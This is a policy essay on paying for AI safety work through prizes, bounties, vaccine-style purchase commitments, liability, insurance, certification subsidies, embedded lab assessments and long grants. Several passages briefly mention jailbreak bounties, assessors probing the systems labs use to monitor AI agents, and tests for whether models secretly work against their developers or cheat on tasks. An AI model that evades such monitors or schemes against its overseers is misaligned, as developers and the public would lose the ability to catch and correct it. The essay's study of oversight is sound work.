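In 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, held a contest for ways to make an AI model reveal what it knows, even when a false answer would satisfy the person checking it. The centre received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000 in prizes. Its own researchers judged the entries and rewarded promising ideas, but nobody measured whether models became safer.

Prizes suit problems whose solutions a judge can check. The entrants bear the risk. If five equally good teams compete for $10 million, the prize is worth $2 million to each on average, and a sensible team will spend no more than that. A prize also does little to encourage routine care, such as reading a monitoring system's alerts every day, because that work is never finished.

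Bounties pay outsiders for each flaw they report. In August 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method of getting past a model's safeguards on many dangerous topics. The results are unusually easy to verify because anyone can repeat the attack.

A government that paid developers bounties for flaws in their own models would be rewarding them for flawed models. If outsiders receive the bounties and the developer pays for them, the developer has a reason to find the flaws first. This encourages careful testing even when outsiders cannot observe it, because careless testing leaves more flaws for them to find. But outsiders can find only flaws that show up in the products they can use, and much of the risk may lie in models that a developer has not released.

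### The vaccine commitment

An advance purchase commitment is a promise to buy a product that does not exist yet, or that nobody makes in large enough quantities. The best-known example is for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. Donors pledged $1.5 billion in 2007. Boston Consulting Group's *The Advance Market Commitment Pilot for Pneumococcal Vaccines* (2016) lists them as the Gates Foundation, Canada, Italy, Norway, Russia and the United Kingdom.

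*Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) describes how companies competed for ten-year contracts to supply vaccine to 73 poorer countries at no more than $3.50 a dose. Each company received a share of the $1.5 billion fund in proportion to the capacity it promised, as an extra payment on its first doses. The expected need was 200 million doses a year, so GSK and Pfizer, which at first promised 30 million doses a year each, secured 15% of the fund, or $225 million, apiece.

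The link to capacity was important because, if the donors had just added a subsidy to each dose, a sole supplier could have built a small factory and still collected the whole fund, only more slowly. A funder that pays for results still has to consider which results a company could produce cheaply without doing the main job.

By 2018 the pneumococcal vaccine reached nearly half of the children in the 73 countries, and Kremer and colleagues estimated that it had saved 700,000 lives. They compared it with the rotavirus vaccine, which the same countries received over a similar period without a commitment. Pneumococcal coverage caught up with the global rate almost five years faster than rotavirus coverage did. At the slower rotavirus pace, 67 million fewer infants would have received the pneumococcal vaccine.

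Kremer, Levin and Snyder, who helped design the scheme, accept that nobody knows what would have happened without it. The vaccines were already in late trials when the donors made their pledge, and demand might have been high anyway. The final evaluation, as summarised by Gavi, which ran the scheme, found no evidence that it sped up research on the vaccines then in development. It found that the scheme increased supply and probably coverage, although there were serious shortages in the first three or four years and little price competition.

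Other critics worried about copying the model too quickly. *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020), by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), called for a closer look at the AMC's effect on access to vaccines, because the international scheme for buying COVID-19 vaccines drew heavily on it.

For AI safety, this is better evidence about spreading a finished tool than about inventing one. A funder could promise to buy a proven method of detecting deception in models on behalf of every developer, at a capped price. It could require developers to pay part of the cost, as the vaccine scheme did with countries, to avoid wasting money on a tool that met the specification but that nobody found useful. However, someone would first have to write the specification, and AI safety has nothing as good as the clinical trials that vaccine buyers could rely on. Tomei,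 Jain and Franklin argued for something less ambitious in *AI Governance through Markets* (2025), listing ordinary procurement among the ways to reward safer AI.

The buyer's commitment to pay also has to be credible. Once a company has spent money on research, the buyer has an incentive to push the price down, and a company that expects this will invest less. Even the vaccine scheme did not rely only on paying for results, since its third supplier, the Serum Institute of India, also received substantial direct funding for its research.

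### Liability when developers and regulators disagree

Strict liability makes a developer pay for harm it has caused, whether or not it was careless. The charge depends on results, so a court has to establish only the harm and its cause. Under a negligence rule, the developer pays only if the court finds that it took too little care, which brings back the problem of proving effort that outsiders cannot see. Courts tend to compare a developer's conduct with industry standards, so a careless developer can escape liability if its competitors are equally careless.

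*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* considers a major accident that leaves a developer with a bill of $20 billion, about the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay it, but many smaller developers could not. OpenAI was a borderline case in 2025. It expected revenue of $13 billion that year but was making large losses, so it would probably have had to raise more money from investors to pay the bill.

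Cristian Trout, who wrote the insurance article, concludes that limited liability is not the industry's main problem. His gut feeling is that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. He may be right about their psychology, but $20 billion is a limit on what insurers can pay, and AI could do far more harm than that. In a catastrophe costing trillions, every developer would have limited liability. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Benjamin Gil Friedman, 2025) proposes a partial remedy, in which the leading developers would share the damages that one of them could not pay.

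Liability has another weakness, which would remain even if every developer could pay. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) model a developer that is more optimistic than the rest of society about the harm its product might do. The developer can release the product to everyone at once, or test it on a limited number of users before deciding whether to release it widely.

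Suppose a product would earn its developer $30 million. A regulator believes it has a 1% chance of doing $5 billion of harm, an expected harm of $50 million, so the product should stay off the market. The developer puts the chance at 0.1%, expects to pay only $5 million in damages, and releases the product, even though it is rich enough to pay the full $5 billion. If the two had agreed about the risk, liability would have led the developer to the decision the regulator wanted.

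The regulator could instead charge the developer in advance, based on the regulator's own estimate of the harm. In this example, a $50 million charge would keep the product off the market. But Guerreiro and colleagues show that an optimistic developer would still test the product on too many people, because it expects the test to go well and lead to a profitable release. The regulator could correct for this only if it knew how optimistic the developer was, and the developer would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less.

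They propose that the regulator decide how many people may take part in the test, then approve or withdraw the product based on the results. In the model, this achieves the best possible outcome, even with limited liability. Charges for realised harm fail under limited liability even if the developer and the regulator agree about the risk.

The argument against relying on liability alone is convincing, but I am less persuaded that approval solves the problem when effort is hidden. In the model, the information from a test depends on how many people use the product, not on how hard anyone looks for problems. The model also uses society's beliefs to evaluate every policy, so the regulator can never be wrong to overrule the developer. But a developer may well know more about its product than the regulator does, in which case requiring approval could keep useful products off the market.

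### When insurers could make AI safer

Insurance can turn a rare, enormous charge into a regular bill. In the rare-accident example, an insurer that agreed to pay the $1 billion charge would need about $10 million a year from a careful developer and $20 million from a careless one, ignoring its own costs and profit. The $10 million discount rewards the careful developer's effort every year, and the developer no longer needs to have $1 billion to pay the charge.

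The insurer still has to tell careful developers from careless ones, but it does not have to prove the difference to anyone. If its inspector is worried after a month in a laboratory, the insurer can quote a higher premium for the following year. It can therefore act on things that are observable but not verifiable, which a tax office paying a subsidy cannot do.

A premium also depends on the insurer's estimate of the risk, which an optimistic developer cannot ignore. But if insurance is optional, an optimistic developer will think the premium is too high and decline to buy insurance. A developer with few assets will also decline, since it could never pay most of the damages anyway. Both are reasons for a government to make insurance compulsory.

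Insurance can create moral hazard, because a developer that knows its insurer will pay has less reason to be careful. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* examines when insurers' efforts to prevent accidents outweigh this effect, and finds that they are most likely to do so for catastrophic accidents that harm outsiders. Customers can punish a developer for an unreliable product by going elsewhere, but the victims of a cyberattack by an escaped model have no such influence.

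The type of insurer also matters. Trout favours a specialised insurer or a mutual, which is owned by the companies it covers. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers only the nuclear industry, employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and adjusts premiums based on what it finds. An insurer that dominates its market can also keep more of the benefit from funding research into preventing accidents.

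Not every insurance mandate would have these effects. Trout contrasts two designs:

| | Would probably do little | Could make developers safer |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy cover | Many developers and the businesses using their models | The few developers of the most advanced models |
| Harms covered | A wide range, mostly small and frequent | Named catastrophes that the insurer may not exclude |
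| Amount of cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Who may provide it | Almost any insurer, including a developer's own subsidiary | Financially strong insurers, but not a developer's own subsidiary |

With small policies, insurers can adjust their prices as claims come in. A single claim on a $2 billion policy would be too costly for that, so they would have to study the risk beforehand. Developers would have to buy from outside insurers, because their own insurance subsidiaries share their interests and would add little discipline.

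Strict liability also matters because an insurer can cut its losses either by preventing harm or by helping its customer avoid blame for it. Under a negligence rule, avoiding blame may be cheaper. Critics of insurance as a form of regulation point to cyber insurance, where insurers have hired lawyers who keep damaging information about security failures hidden. Strict liability weakens the incentive to hide such information, because the developer has to pay even if nobody can show that it was careless.

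The evidence from other industries is mixed but fits this pattern. In the studies Trout reviews, insurance seems to have reduced large pollution accidents, such as leaks from underground storage tanks. It had little benefit for frequent small pollution and sometimes made things worse. In one study of American car insurance, drivers who agreed to let their insurer monitor them became 30% safer. But AI developers are harder to monitor than drivers and have had far fewer accidents for an insurer to learn from.

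Insurers also seem unlikely to offer the cover. People in the industry told Trout that a few insurers might provide up to a few hundred million dollars, at a yearly premium of 6 to 10% of the maximum payout. Cyber insurance typically costs 0.05 to 0.5%. He expects the market to fail above about $500 million. He suggests that governments encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, and threaten to make existing insurers provide the cover jointly if the developers do not. Trout works for an AI insurance company, and his proposal would create a large market for AI insurance, although the company did not fund the research.

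Insurers have priced some rare risks well, including nuclear accidents, when they knew what kind of event to expect. They did much worse with terrorism before September 2001 and with business closures in the pandemic, because they had not seriously considered losses on that scale. They may overlook some AI risks in the same way, and no private insurer could pay for the worst of them. Trout has argued elsewhere that the government should insure those risks and charge developers a premium based on how dangerous their work is. The premium would be a tax on expected harm, and officials would have to estimate the risk without any accidents to learn from.

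## The case for inspecting first and paying on certification

A funder can also send inspectors into the laboratory before it pays. How much effort stays hidden depends partly on what a developer lets outsiders see, and a funder can pay for more access. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks inside Anthropic, attacking some of the systems the company uses to monitor its own AI agents. Charnock, Williams and colleagues report in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) that this was the first assessment of its kind. It found several previously unknown weaknesses that an audit of Anthropic's spending would have missed.

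A certification-contingent subsidy, which goes only to developers that pass an inspection, partly solves the problem of proof. A court can easily establish whether a named inspector signed a certificate, even though it cannot judge whether a team tested a model carefully. If the funder and the developer agree in advance to accept the inspector's verdict, payment can depend on an opinion that the inspector could never prove, so the scheme is only as reliable as the inspector.

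### Certified subsidies and penalties in a race

Jensen, Trager and Emery-Xu compare three policies in a model where developers race to build advanced AI and divide their resources between safety and performance. The first policy is a subsidy that developers can spend only on safety. Under the second, an auditor checks each developer's spending plans. A developer whose plans reach a required level of safety gets a subsidy on all its spending, including spending on performance. The third policy has the same audit but no subsidy, and developers that fail the audit pay a penalty.

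*Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*, written by one of the three under the name quevivasbien, summarises the results. Each policy does more for safety than cheap computing power that developers can use as they like. The certified subsidy and the penalty can be significantly more cost-effective than the safety-only subsidy, and can produce significantly more safety.

Paying on certification may cost the funder less than subsidizing spending, because a subsidy refunds part of every unit of safety spending, including the units the developer would have bought anyway. In the small model, at the best refund rate, the developer spends 1.30 and the funder pays 0.69. If the funder instead offered a lump sum for certified spending of 1.30, the developer would accept 0.58, and the funder would get the same effort for about a sixth less.

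It gains much more if the inspector can certify effort as well.

| What the inspector certifies | Spending *k* | Effort *e* | Payment needed | Net value | Part of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending only | 1.30 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 33% |
| Both, at 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 1.50 | 68% |
| Both, at 1.5 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.47 | 1.88 | 92% |
| Both, at 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.85 | 2.00 | 100% |

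Certifying both inputs at 1 costs the funder less than the best spending subsidy and closes twice as much of the gap. An outcome payment worth half of the social value closes slightly more (73%) but costs 1.37 before any joining fee. These figures exclude the cost of inspection and assume the inspector never makes a mistake.

The auditor in the race model sees only spending plans, so the model doesn't include hidden effort. Its results are a reason to prefer a threshold to a refund, but they don't show that inspectors can tell good safety work from bad.

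Giving money to developers that already seem safe could cause two problems. A careful developer might become less careful once it has the money, and its less careful rivals might take more risks to keep up. quevivasbien argues that a certified subsidy avoids both, because a developer qualifies only if it will meet the standard after receiving the subsidy. Rivals can qualify too, but one that finds the standard too expensive would still face competitors with subsidised computing, so the second problem may not disappear completely.

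Developers might even welcome penalties. Each may prefer that everyone be careful, yet gain by cutting corners when the others are careful. A large enough penalty removes that gain, and a developer may accept a harsh one because it also binds its rivals. Penalties cost the funder nothing beyond the inspections. But only a government could impose one on a developer that had not agreed to it, and limited liability caps penalties as it caps any other charge.

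### How much has to depend on an inspection

Suppose an inspector examines a piece of safety work with probability *p* and, if the developer has shirked, detects this with probability *d*. The developer loses a sum *S* if the inspector catches it, and doing the work properly costs *c*. A careful developer ends up with *S* − *c*. One that shirks keeps *S* unless it is caught, so it averages (1 − *pd*)*S*. Being careful pays if

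*S* − *c* > (1 − *pd*)*S*, or *pdS* > *c*.

The chance of inspection, times the chance of detection, times the sum at stake must exceed the cost of the effort.

For example, suppose careful testing costs $10 million, and the inspector looks at half of the developer's tests and recognises a careless one 40% of the time. A developer that shirks has a 20% chance of losing whatever money depends on the inspection, so that amount must be at least $50 million for the expected loss to match the $10 million saved. If only Matrix's $10 million credit depended on the inspection, shirking would cost the developer $2 million on average and save it $10 million.

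The sum at stake is $50 million, a twentieth of the $1 billion charge in the rare-accident example, because carelessness now raises the chance of losing the money by 20 percentage points instead of one. More developers can afford to lose the smaller sum.

Inspectors also sometimes fail careful developers by mistake. If an inspection does this with probability *f*, the condition becomes *p*(*d* − *f*)*S* > *c*. If *f* is 10%, the stake required in the example rises from $50 million to about $67 million.

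If the whole stake is a subsidy, the funder pays $50 million for work that costs $10 million. It can avoid this by paying $10 million and asking the developer for a $40 million deposit, which it returns with the certificate, but a developer that cannot spare $40 million could not take part. The funder could instead improve inspection. If the chance of catching a careless developer rose from 20% to 50%, a $20 million subsidy would be enough, so the better inspection would be worth up to $30 million to a funder that does not take deposits. This is the strongest argument for paying for access before anything else.

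### When random checks beat a fixed rule

The condition also holds if the funder inspects half as often and doubles the stake, which halves the cost of inspection. In *Clause for Concern*, Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues work out the consequences of this trade-off. The buyer in their model gets a free first signal about an agent's work and can pay for a second opinion. In one of their examples, checking whether AI-written code runs costs almost nothing, but a skilled programmer charges to read it.

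If the buyer can commit to random checks, there is provably no best contract that uses them, generally speaking, because the buyer can always save a little more by checking less often and paying more after a good result. The cheapest contracts promise an enormous payment that the agent has almost no chance of receiving. No real budget could cover that payment, and no cautious agent would accept those terms.

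A best contract exists again under either of two restrictions. The first is that the buyer cannot commit in advance to the probability of an inspection, so it must be willing to inspect when the time comes. The second is that an inspection can only lower the agent's pay. Random inspections can still beat a fixed rule under each restriction. In one example, an inspection costs 1, and the agent chooses between a useful action that costs it 1 and two others that are free.

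| Rule | Chance of inspection after the better first signal | Buyer's average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 100% | 6.6 |
| Random, and inspection can only lower pay | 62.5% | 6.375 |
| Random, with no commitment to the odds | 52.5% | 6.315 |

Random checks save only 3 to 4% here, all from skipped inspections. The agent's pay averages 6 under every rule, six times what the work costs, because the signals are such weak evidence of effort. Garbuz and colleagues also prove that random checks cannot get an agent to do anything that a fixed rule could not. In computer experiments, they found evidence that randomness does not help at all when the agent has only two possible actions, but they cannot explain why.

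A developer that knows the date of an inspection can prepare for it. This model leaves that out, but for a funder of AI safety it is a better reason to make inspections unpredictable.

Some of the other results are discouraging. In one case, an agent can produce something worth 2 at a cost of 1, but the buyer can only check the work by paying another 1 for an inspection. Paying for both uses up the whole value, though the work would leave a surplus of 1 if the two cooperated. Finding the best contract is also NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast on every large problem. If the buyer inspects too few of the possible signals, the agent can slack in a way that no check detects. The problem is manageable when the agent has only a few possible actions, but a developer can be careless in many ways.

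### Inspectors inside the laboratories

By late 2026 outside assessors had started to get some of the access that certification would need. Regulators already inspect nuclear plants, banks and meat producers on site. Charnock and colleagues call the AI version an embedded assessment, in which independent evaluators get access comparable to that of employees doing similar work.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the purpose as closing the gap between the evaluators' understanding of the company's systems and the company's own. Anthropic cannot publish everything, because some information would help attackers or competitors. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company compares the arrangement to regulators stationing examiners inside large banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect.

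OpenAI named its four assessors on 16 November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are METR, Apollo, Goodfire (which studies the inner workings of models) and Transluce (another AI research laboratory). Their assignments differ considerably, according to ITPro, Mother Jones and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor | Developer | What it examines | Terms |
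|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Publishes without Anthropic's approval |
| SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| Apollo | OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against the company, and whether it would notice | Four months, two public reports |
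| METR | OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower scope than METR's own proposal for such assessments |
| Transluce | OpenAI | OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | Six weeks, with models, documents and researchers that OpenAI approves in advance |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but also publishes |

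Reuters reports that Anthropic is building three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Those in the first tier, such as SecureBio, do narrow investigations and need permission to publish. Those in the second see more and have publication rights similar to those of METR, which is in the third. Even colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what METR's team is doing.

Under the terms that thezvi quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. The rules on staff are stricter. Boise State Public Radio reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches the assessors, OpenAI must be brought in before any substantive conversation. So an engineer with doubts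 about a test is unlikely to raise them with the assessors.

Charnock and colleagues want assessments to run continuously and assessors to publish detailed reports at least every quarter. The assessments would start with how developers monitor their AI agents, what they allow those agents to do, and whether the models are aligned. A developer could refuse an assessor's request for further information only if it had a specific reason and shared it with the assessor. Serious problems would go to the board and, eventually, to a government body.

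None of the published terms makes payment depend on what the assessors find. These assessments raise the chance of detecting poor work, but the developer risks little beyond its reputation.

A funder could begin by paying for the access itself. A court could easily establish whether a developer had let assessors read its internal messages, speak to any employee and publish without its approval. Those conditions could go into a contract now, before anyone agrees on how to grade what the assessors find.

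### The White House Accord

The US government has encouraged inspection without paying for it. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using Trump's new term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers of controls and audits:

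- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, during both training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the other three

The accord has had some effect, since OpenAI presented its November assessments as partly fulfilling it. But it falls well short of a certification scheme. According to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the external auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended". A company with weak controls could therefore pass if they worked as it intended.

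Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method. They will meet regularly to develop standards. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, adds that the accord has no penalties and does not require the audits to be published, and that it does not slow developers down in his model of the race. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

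The signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law. Illinois has already legislated on one of them. According to Charnock and colleagues, its SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law's safety requirements. A funder could tie payment to audits like these and avoid the cost of building its own inspectorate, though the developer would still hire the auditor.

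### Prizes for better inspection tools

Some inspection could happen without anyone reading a developer's secrets. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, proposes a consortium of government and industry to develop ways of verifying how developers use their chips, and describes several candidates. Meters could record a data centre's power use, from which inspectors could infer what kind of work the chips are doing. An inspector could automatically re-run a small sample of the work to check that it matches what the developer reported. A trusted AI system could read sensitive files, answer a question such as whether the company had kept to an agreement, and then have its memory wiped.

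The consortium would offer two kinds of prizes, funded mainly by philanthropists. Simple prizes would go to whoever solved a well-defined problem, such as identifying a type of computing work from power readings. In a larger contest, each team would get a small cluster of real chips, and the teams would make mock agreements about how to use them. A team could win money by breaking an agreement without getting caught or by proving that another team had broken one. This design seems sensible because a developer with $50 million at stake would look for the same loopholes.

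The technology is a long way from use. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on verifying AI computing, and most of the promising methods have no working prototype. Most of these methods would also verify how developers use their chips, not how well they do the work. That would help an auditor tell whether a safety team got the computing it was promised, and might expose some relabelling, but most hidden effort would stay hidden. The AI inspector is the exception, since it could in principle read everything a developer refuses to show people. It would have to be reliable enough for both sides to accept its answer.

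### What inspectors still miss

Even METR's staff at Anthropic cannot normally see the architecture of the models, partly because METR also works with other developers. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in could not query the OpenAI model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. Better terms would fix gaps like these, but an inspector still would not know whether a more imaginative tester would have found something that the developer's own team missed.

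Paying for work that inspectors examine can also give a developer a reason to neglect uninspected work, if the same engineers do both. Charnock and colleagues would like assessors to search widely enough to find problems that nobody thought to look for, but that is hard to combine with a fixed standard for payment.

A more serious problem is that putting money at stake may make inspection less effective. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. Employees might be less open if a frank remark could cost the company $50 million. If that halved the chance of detecting careless work in the worked example, the necessary stake would double to $100 million, giving employees even more reason to keep quiet. A funder might do better to pay for access and published reports for a few years, and attach large sums only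 to failings that inspectors can establish without the staff's help.

### Who chooses and pays the inspectors

How carefully an inspector works is also hidden effort. Anthropic and OpenAI choose who assesses them, so an inspector who wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that critics of private auditing have compared the problem to conflicts of interest in accountancy, and that some of them think only state regulation would be enough.

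METR takes no money from AI companies. It relies on donations from individuals and philanthropic organisations and on support from public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. By contrast, Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture, another of its evaluators, have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards together. Anthropic itself says evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate. It is hard to see how Accenture could meet that condition, at least for any certificate that a funder would pay on.

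An outside funder is well placed to solve this part of the problem. It can choose the inspectors, pay them the same whatever they conclude, and send a second team to repeat some of their work. But it still needs the developer to give the inspectors access, and few people are both skilled enough to assess the most advanced models and independent of the companies that build them.

### Stopping at the pass mark

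A developer paid on certification has little reason to exceed the standard. In the small model, a developer that has reached the certified level of 1 for both inputs would gain only 0.3 from another unit of effort, which costs 1, so it stops there. A payment based on outcomes would keep rewarding it for doing more.

A single pass mark can also drive developers away. The payment of 0.55 is just enough for the developer in the model. A developer with 10% higher costs would need 0.64, so it would reject the offer and supply only 0.2 of each input. A spending subsidy would still have led it to do some extra work. The funder could pay enough to attract such developers, but it would then overpay those with lower costs.

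Offering several grades of certificate would help with both problems. A developer could collect 0.55 for reaching 1 and a further 0.92 for reaching 1.5, and one with high costs could settle for a grade below 1. The more grades there are, the closer the scheme comes to paying on results, and the more precisely inspectors have to measure safety. Inspectors may be able to tell a careless developer from a competent one, but they would find it much harder to defend a decision worth tens of millions of dollars about whether a competent developer was good or very good.

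## The case for grants without result targets

A funder that cannot measure safety precisely could give people or institutions it trusts a fixed sum for a fixed period, whatever they find, instead of trying to pay for safety by the unit. If the funder can measure only part of the work, rewarding that part can be worse than paying a flat fee, even though the agent in the textbook example does best by idling when paid this way.

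### Paying for the part that can be counted

Pay affects what people work on as well as how hard they work. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) study this in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, where an agent divides effort between several tasks. In one of their examples, a school that pays teachers for their pupils' scores in basic skills gives them a reason to spend less time on curiosity and clear writing, which the tests don't measure.

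A safety team faces a similar choice. It can run more routine tests, which an auditor can count, or trace known problems to their causes, which takes persistence that no auditor can verify. Suppose the team has 1,000 hours a month. One more test takes 10 hours and is worth $5,000 to society. Tracing one more problem takes 100 hours and is worth $100,000. The team still needs to run some tests to find problems to trace.

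With a fixed grant, the team runs 50 tests and traces five problems. When the funder offers a bonus for each test, the team runs 80 tests but traces only two problems. The 30 extra tests are worth $150,000, but tracing the other three problems would have been worth $300,000, so the bonus leaves society $150,000 worse off.

The best bonus for a test is the value of the test minus the value of the other work it displaces. Here each extra test is worth $5,000 but displaces $10,000 of other work (a tenth of a problem), so the best bonus would be −$5,000. In practice, a funder could not charge for tests, because the team would stop reporting them, so it should pay no bonus. If the team responded partly by working longer hours, each test might displace only $4,000 of other work. The best bonus would then be $1,000, a fifth of what the test is worth.

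Holmstrom and Milgrom's general formula for the bonus is

(*B*₁ − *B*₂*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂) / [1 + *r*σ²(*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂)].

*B*₁ is the value of a little more measured work, and *B*₂ is the value of a little more unmeasured work. The *C* terms describe how quickly the agent's costs rise, and *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ is the amount of unmeasured work that one more unit of measured work displaces. The denominator makes the bonus smaller when the agent dislikes risk (*r*) and the measure is noisy (σ²). If running tests makes it easier to trace problems, *C*₁₂ is negative, and the funder should pay more for tests. The small model leaves out these interactions because spending and effort don't compete in its cost formula.

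In the most extreme case, the agent can move its hours freely between the tasks, and the unmeasured one is essential. Any bonus for the measured task then draws all the effort away from the unmeasured one, so a fixed payment is best even if the agent doesn't mind risk. But this result depends on the agent being willing to do some work without a bonus, unlike the agent in the textbook example.

There is some evidence that companies behave as the theory predicts. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite studies of electronics firms in which the best predictor of whether a firm employed its own sales staff, instead of using independent agents, was how hard it was to measure each person's sales.

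### Paying late enough for exploration

New safety methods often fail at first, so a funder that punishes early failure will keep researchers on the methods they already know. Manso (2011) models this in *Motivating Innovation* with an agent who, in each of two periods, can idle, use a familiar method or try a new one.

For example, suppose a team's usual method finds a serious flaw in half of all years. A new method is equally likely to be useless or to find a flaw in 90% of years, so it has a 45% chance of finding one in its first year. The team can learn from that year's result, keeping the new method if it succeeds and returning to the old one if it fails. Over two years the team finds 1.13 flaws on average, compared with 1 if it never tries the new method.

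A bonus for finding a flaw in the first year would favour the old method, which succeeds 50% of the time. A bonus for finding flaws in both years would favour the new method, because a team that tries it finds flaws in both years 40.5% of the time, compared with 25% for a team using the old one. In Manso's model, the best contract for encouraging exploration pays nothing for early success and rewards success in the second period, including by agents who failed in the first. If the new method is unlikely to succeed, the contract may also reward early failure, since failing early can be better evidence of exploration than succeeding twice.

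The funder has to commit to these terms in advance. With one-period contracts, encouraging exploration costs the funder more and is sometimes impossible. The threat of dismissal discourages idling but also makes the familiar method more attractive.

Manso's contract still pays for results, only later. This makes it a good argument for long grants with a serious review at the end, but a much weaker one for ignoring results.

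### Renewal as the reward

A funder can also renew a grant to reward work whose quality it can judge but not prove. Economists call this a relational contract, an informal agreement that both sides keep because the relationship is worth more to them than breaking the agreement would be.

Suppose a research group could save $200,000 this year by working carelessly, and the funder has a 50% chance of noticing and refusing to renew its grant. As with inspections, the group is better off working carefully if it has enough to lose, in this case future grants worth at least $400,000 to it today. If the group expects renewal every year, then at 10% interest the grant only has to leave it $40,000 a year better off than its next-best option. If the grant can be renewed only once, it has to leave the group $440,000 better off in that one extra year.

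The group never has to pay anything back, so it doesn't need $400,000 in the bank, and the funder doesn't need to convince a court.

If the funder promises a bonus for good work that only it can judge, it can save money by claiming to be disappointed. Refusing to renew is more credible because the funder also loses a team it would have liked to keep. *Relational Incentive Contracts* (Levin, 2000) finds that when the two sides judge performance privately, the best informal agreements rely on the possibility of ending the relationship. The drawback is that some good relationships will end because of bad luck or a mistaken judgement.

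The recipient also has to believe that the funder will still be there to make future grants. A government programme that may disappear after the next budget can give little assurance of that.

### Evidence from biomedical research

The best-known evidence for long, flexible grants comes from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a US nonprofit that funds "people, not projects". *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared HHMI investigators with scientists funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US public funder of medical research. HHMI usually appointed scientists for five years and let them change direction, while the typical NIH grant lasted three to five years and paid for a particular project.

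HHMI did not choose its investigators at random, so Azoulay and colleagues needed a control group of similar scientists. They started with 73 investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995, and 393 scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. They dropped people with no close counterpart in the other group, which left 69 investigators and 348 prizewinners. They then gave more weight to the prizewinners who most resembled the investigators, and compared how each group's output changed.

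| Papers published | Increase, preferred estimate | Increase, without weighting |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | 39% | 19% |
| Among the 5% most cited | 55% | 34% |
| Among the 1% most cited | 97% | 44% |

HHMI investigators also failed more often, publishing 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment. Exploration should produce more failures, and the increase is harder to explain if HHMI simply picked the best scientists. The two groups' output began to diverge only four or five years after the appointments, so a funder that judged the programme after three years would have seen no benefit.

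The blog Nintil argues that these effects seem too large to be credible. Before their appointment, HHMI investigators already had an average of 8.5 papers among the 1% most cited, compared with 3.7 for the control group. The statistical model explained only about 16% of the variation in who was appointed, and HHMI's judges may have seen promise that the data didn't capture. Nintil therefore favors the lower estimates. Azoulay and colleagues prefer the higher ones, because the unweighted comparison can mislead if the two groups were already on different paths. Neither method can rule out that the judges were good at spotting people who were about to do bold work.

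HHMI investigators also had more money and did not publish more papers per dollar. Nintil finds a similar pattern in an evaluation of the Pioneer award, the NIH's programme of flexible five-year grants. Its winners produced more highly cited and innovative work than comparable scientists, but the same money spent on ordinary grants would have produced about twice as many papers. Eighty percent of the applicants who did not win pursued at least part of their proposed research anyway.

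*Money, Time, and Grant Design* (Myers and Tham, 2023) separated the effect of a grant's terms from the choice of recipient. Myers and Tham asked professors at US research universities how a hypothetical grant of random size and length would change their work. Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks, but not untenured ones. Changing a grant's size or length by 15 to 30% changed the chance of choosing a given strategy by only 1 or 2 percentage points.

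The grant terms had no detectable effect on whether professors would put more effort into accuracy or reliability, the survey's closest measure of careful safety work. Professors may not predict their own behaviour well, and the survey did not test anything as generous as an HHMI appointment. But Myers and Tham conclude that grant design matters more through who applies than through how recipients behave, which also fits the doubts about the HHMI study. A funder should probably expect long grants to help good researchers be bolder, but should not count on them to make anyone more careful.

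### The Alignment Project

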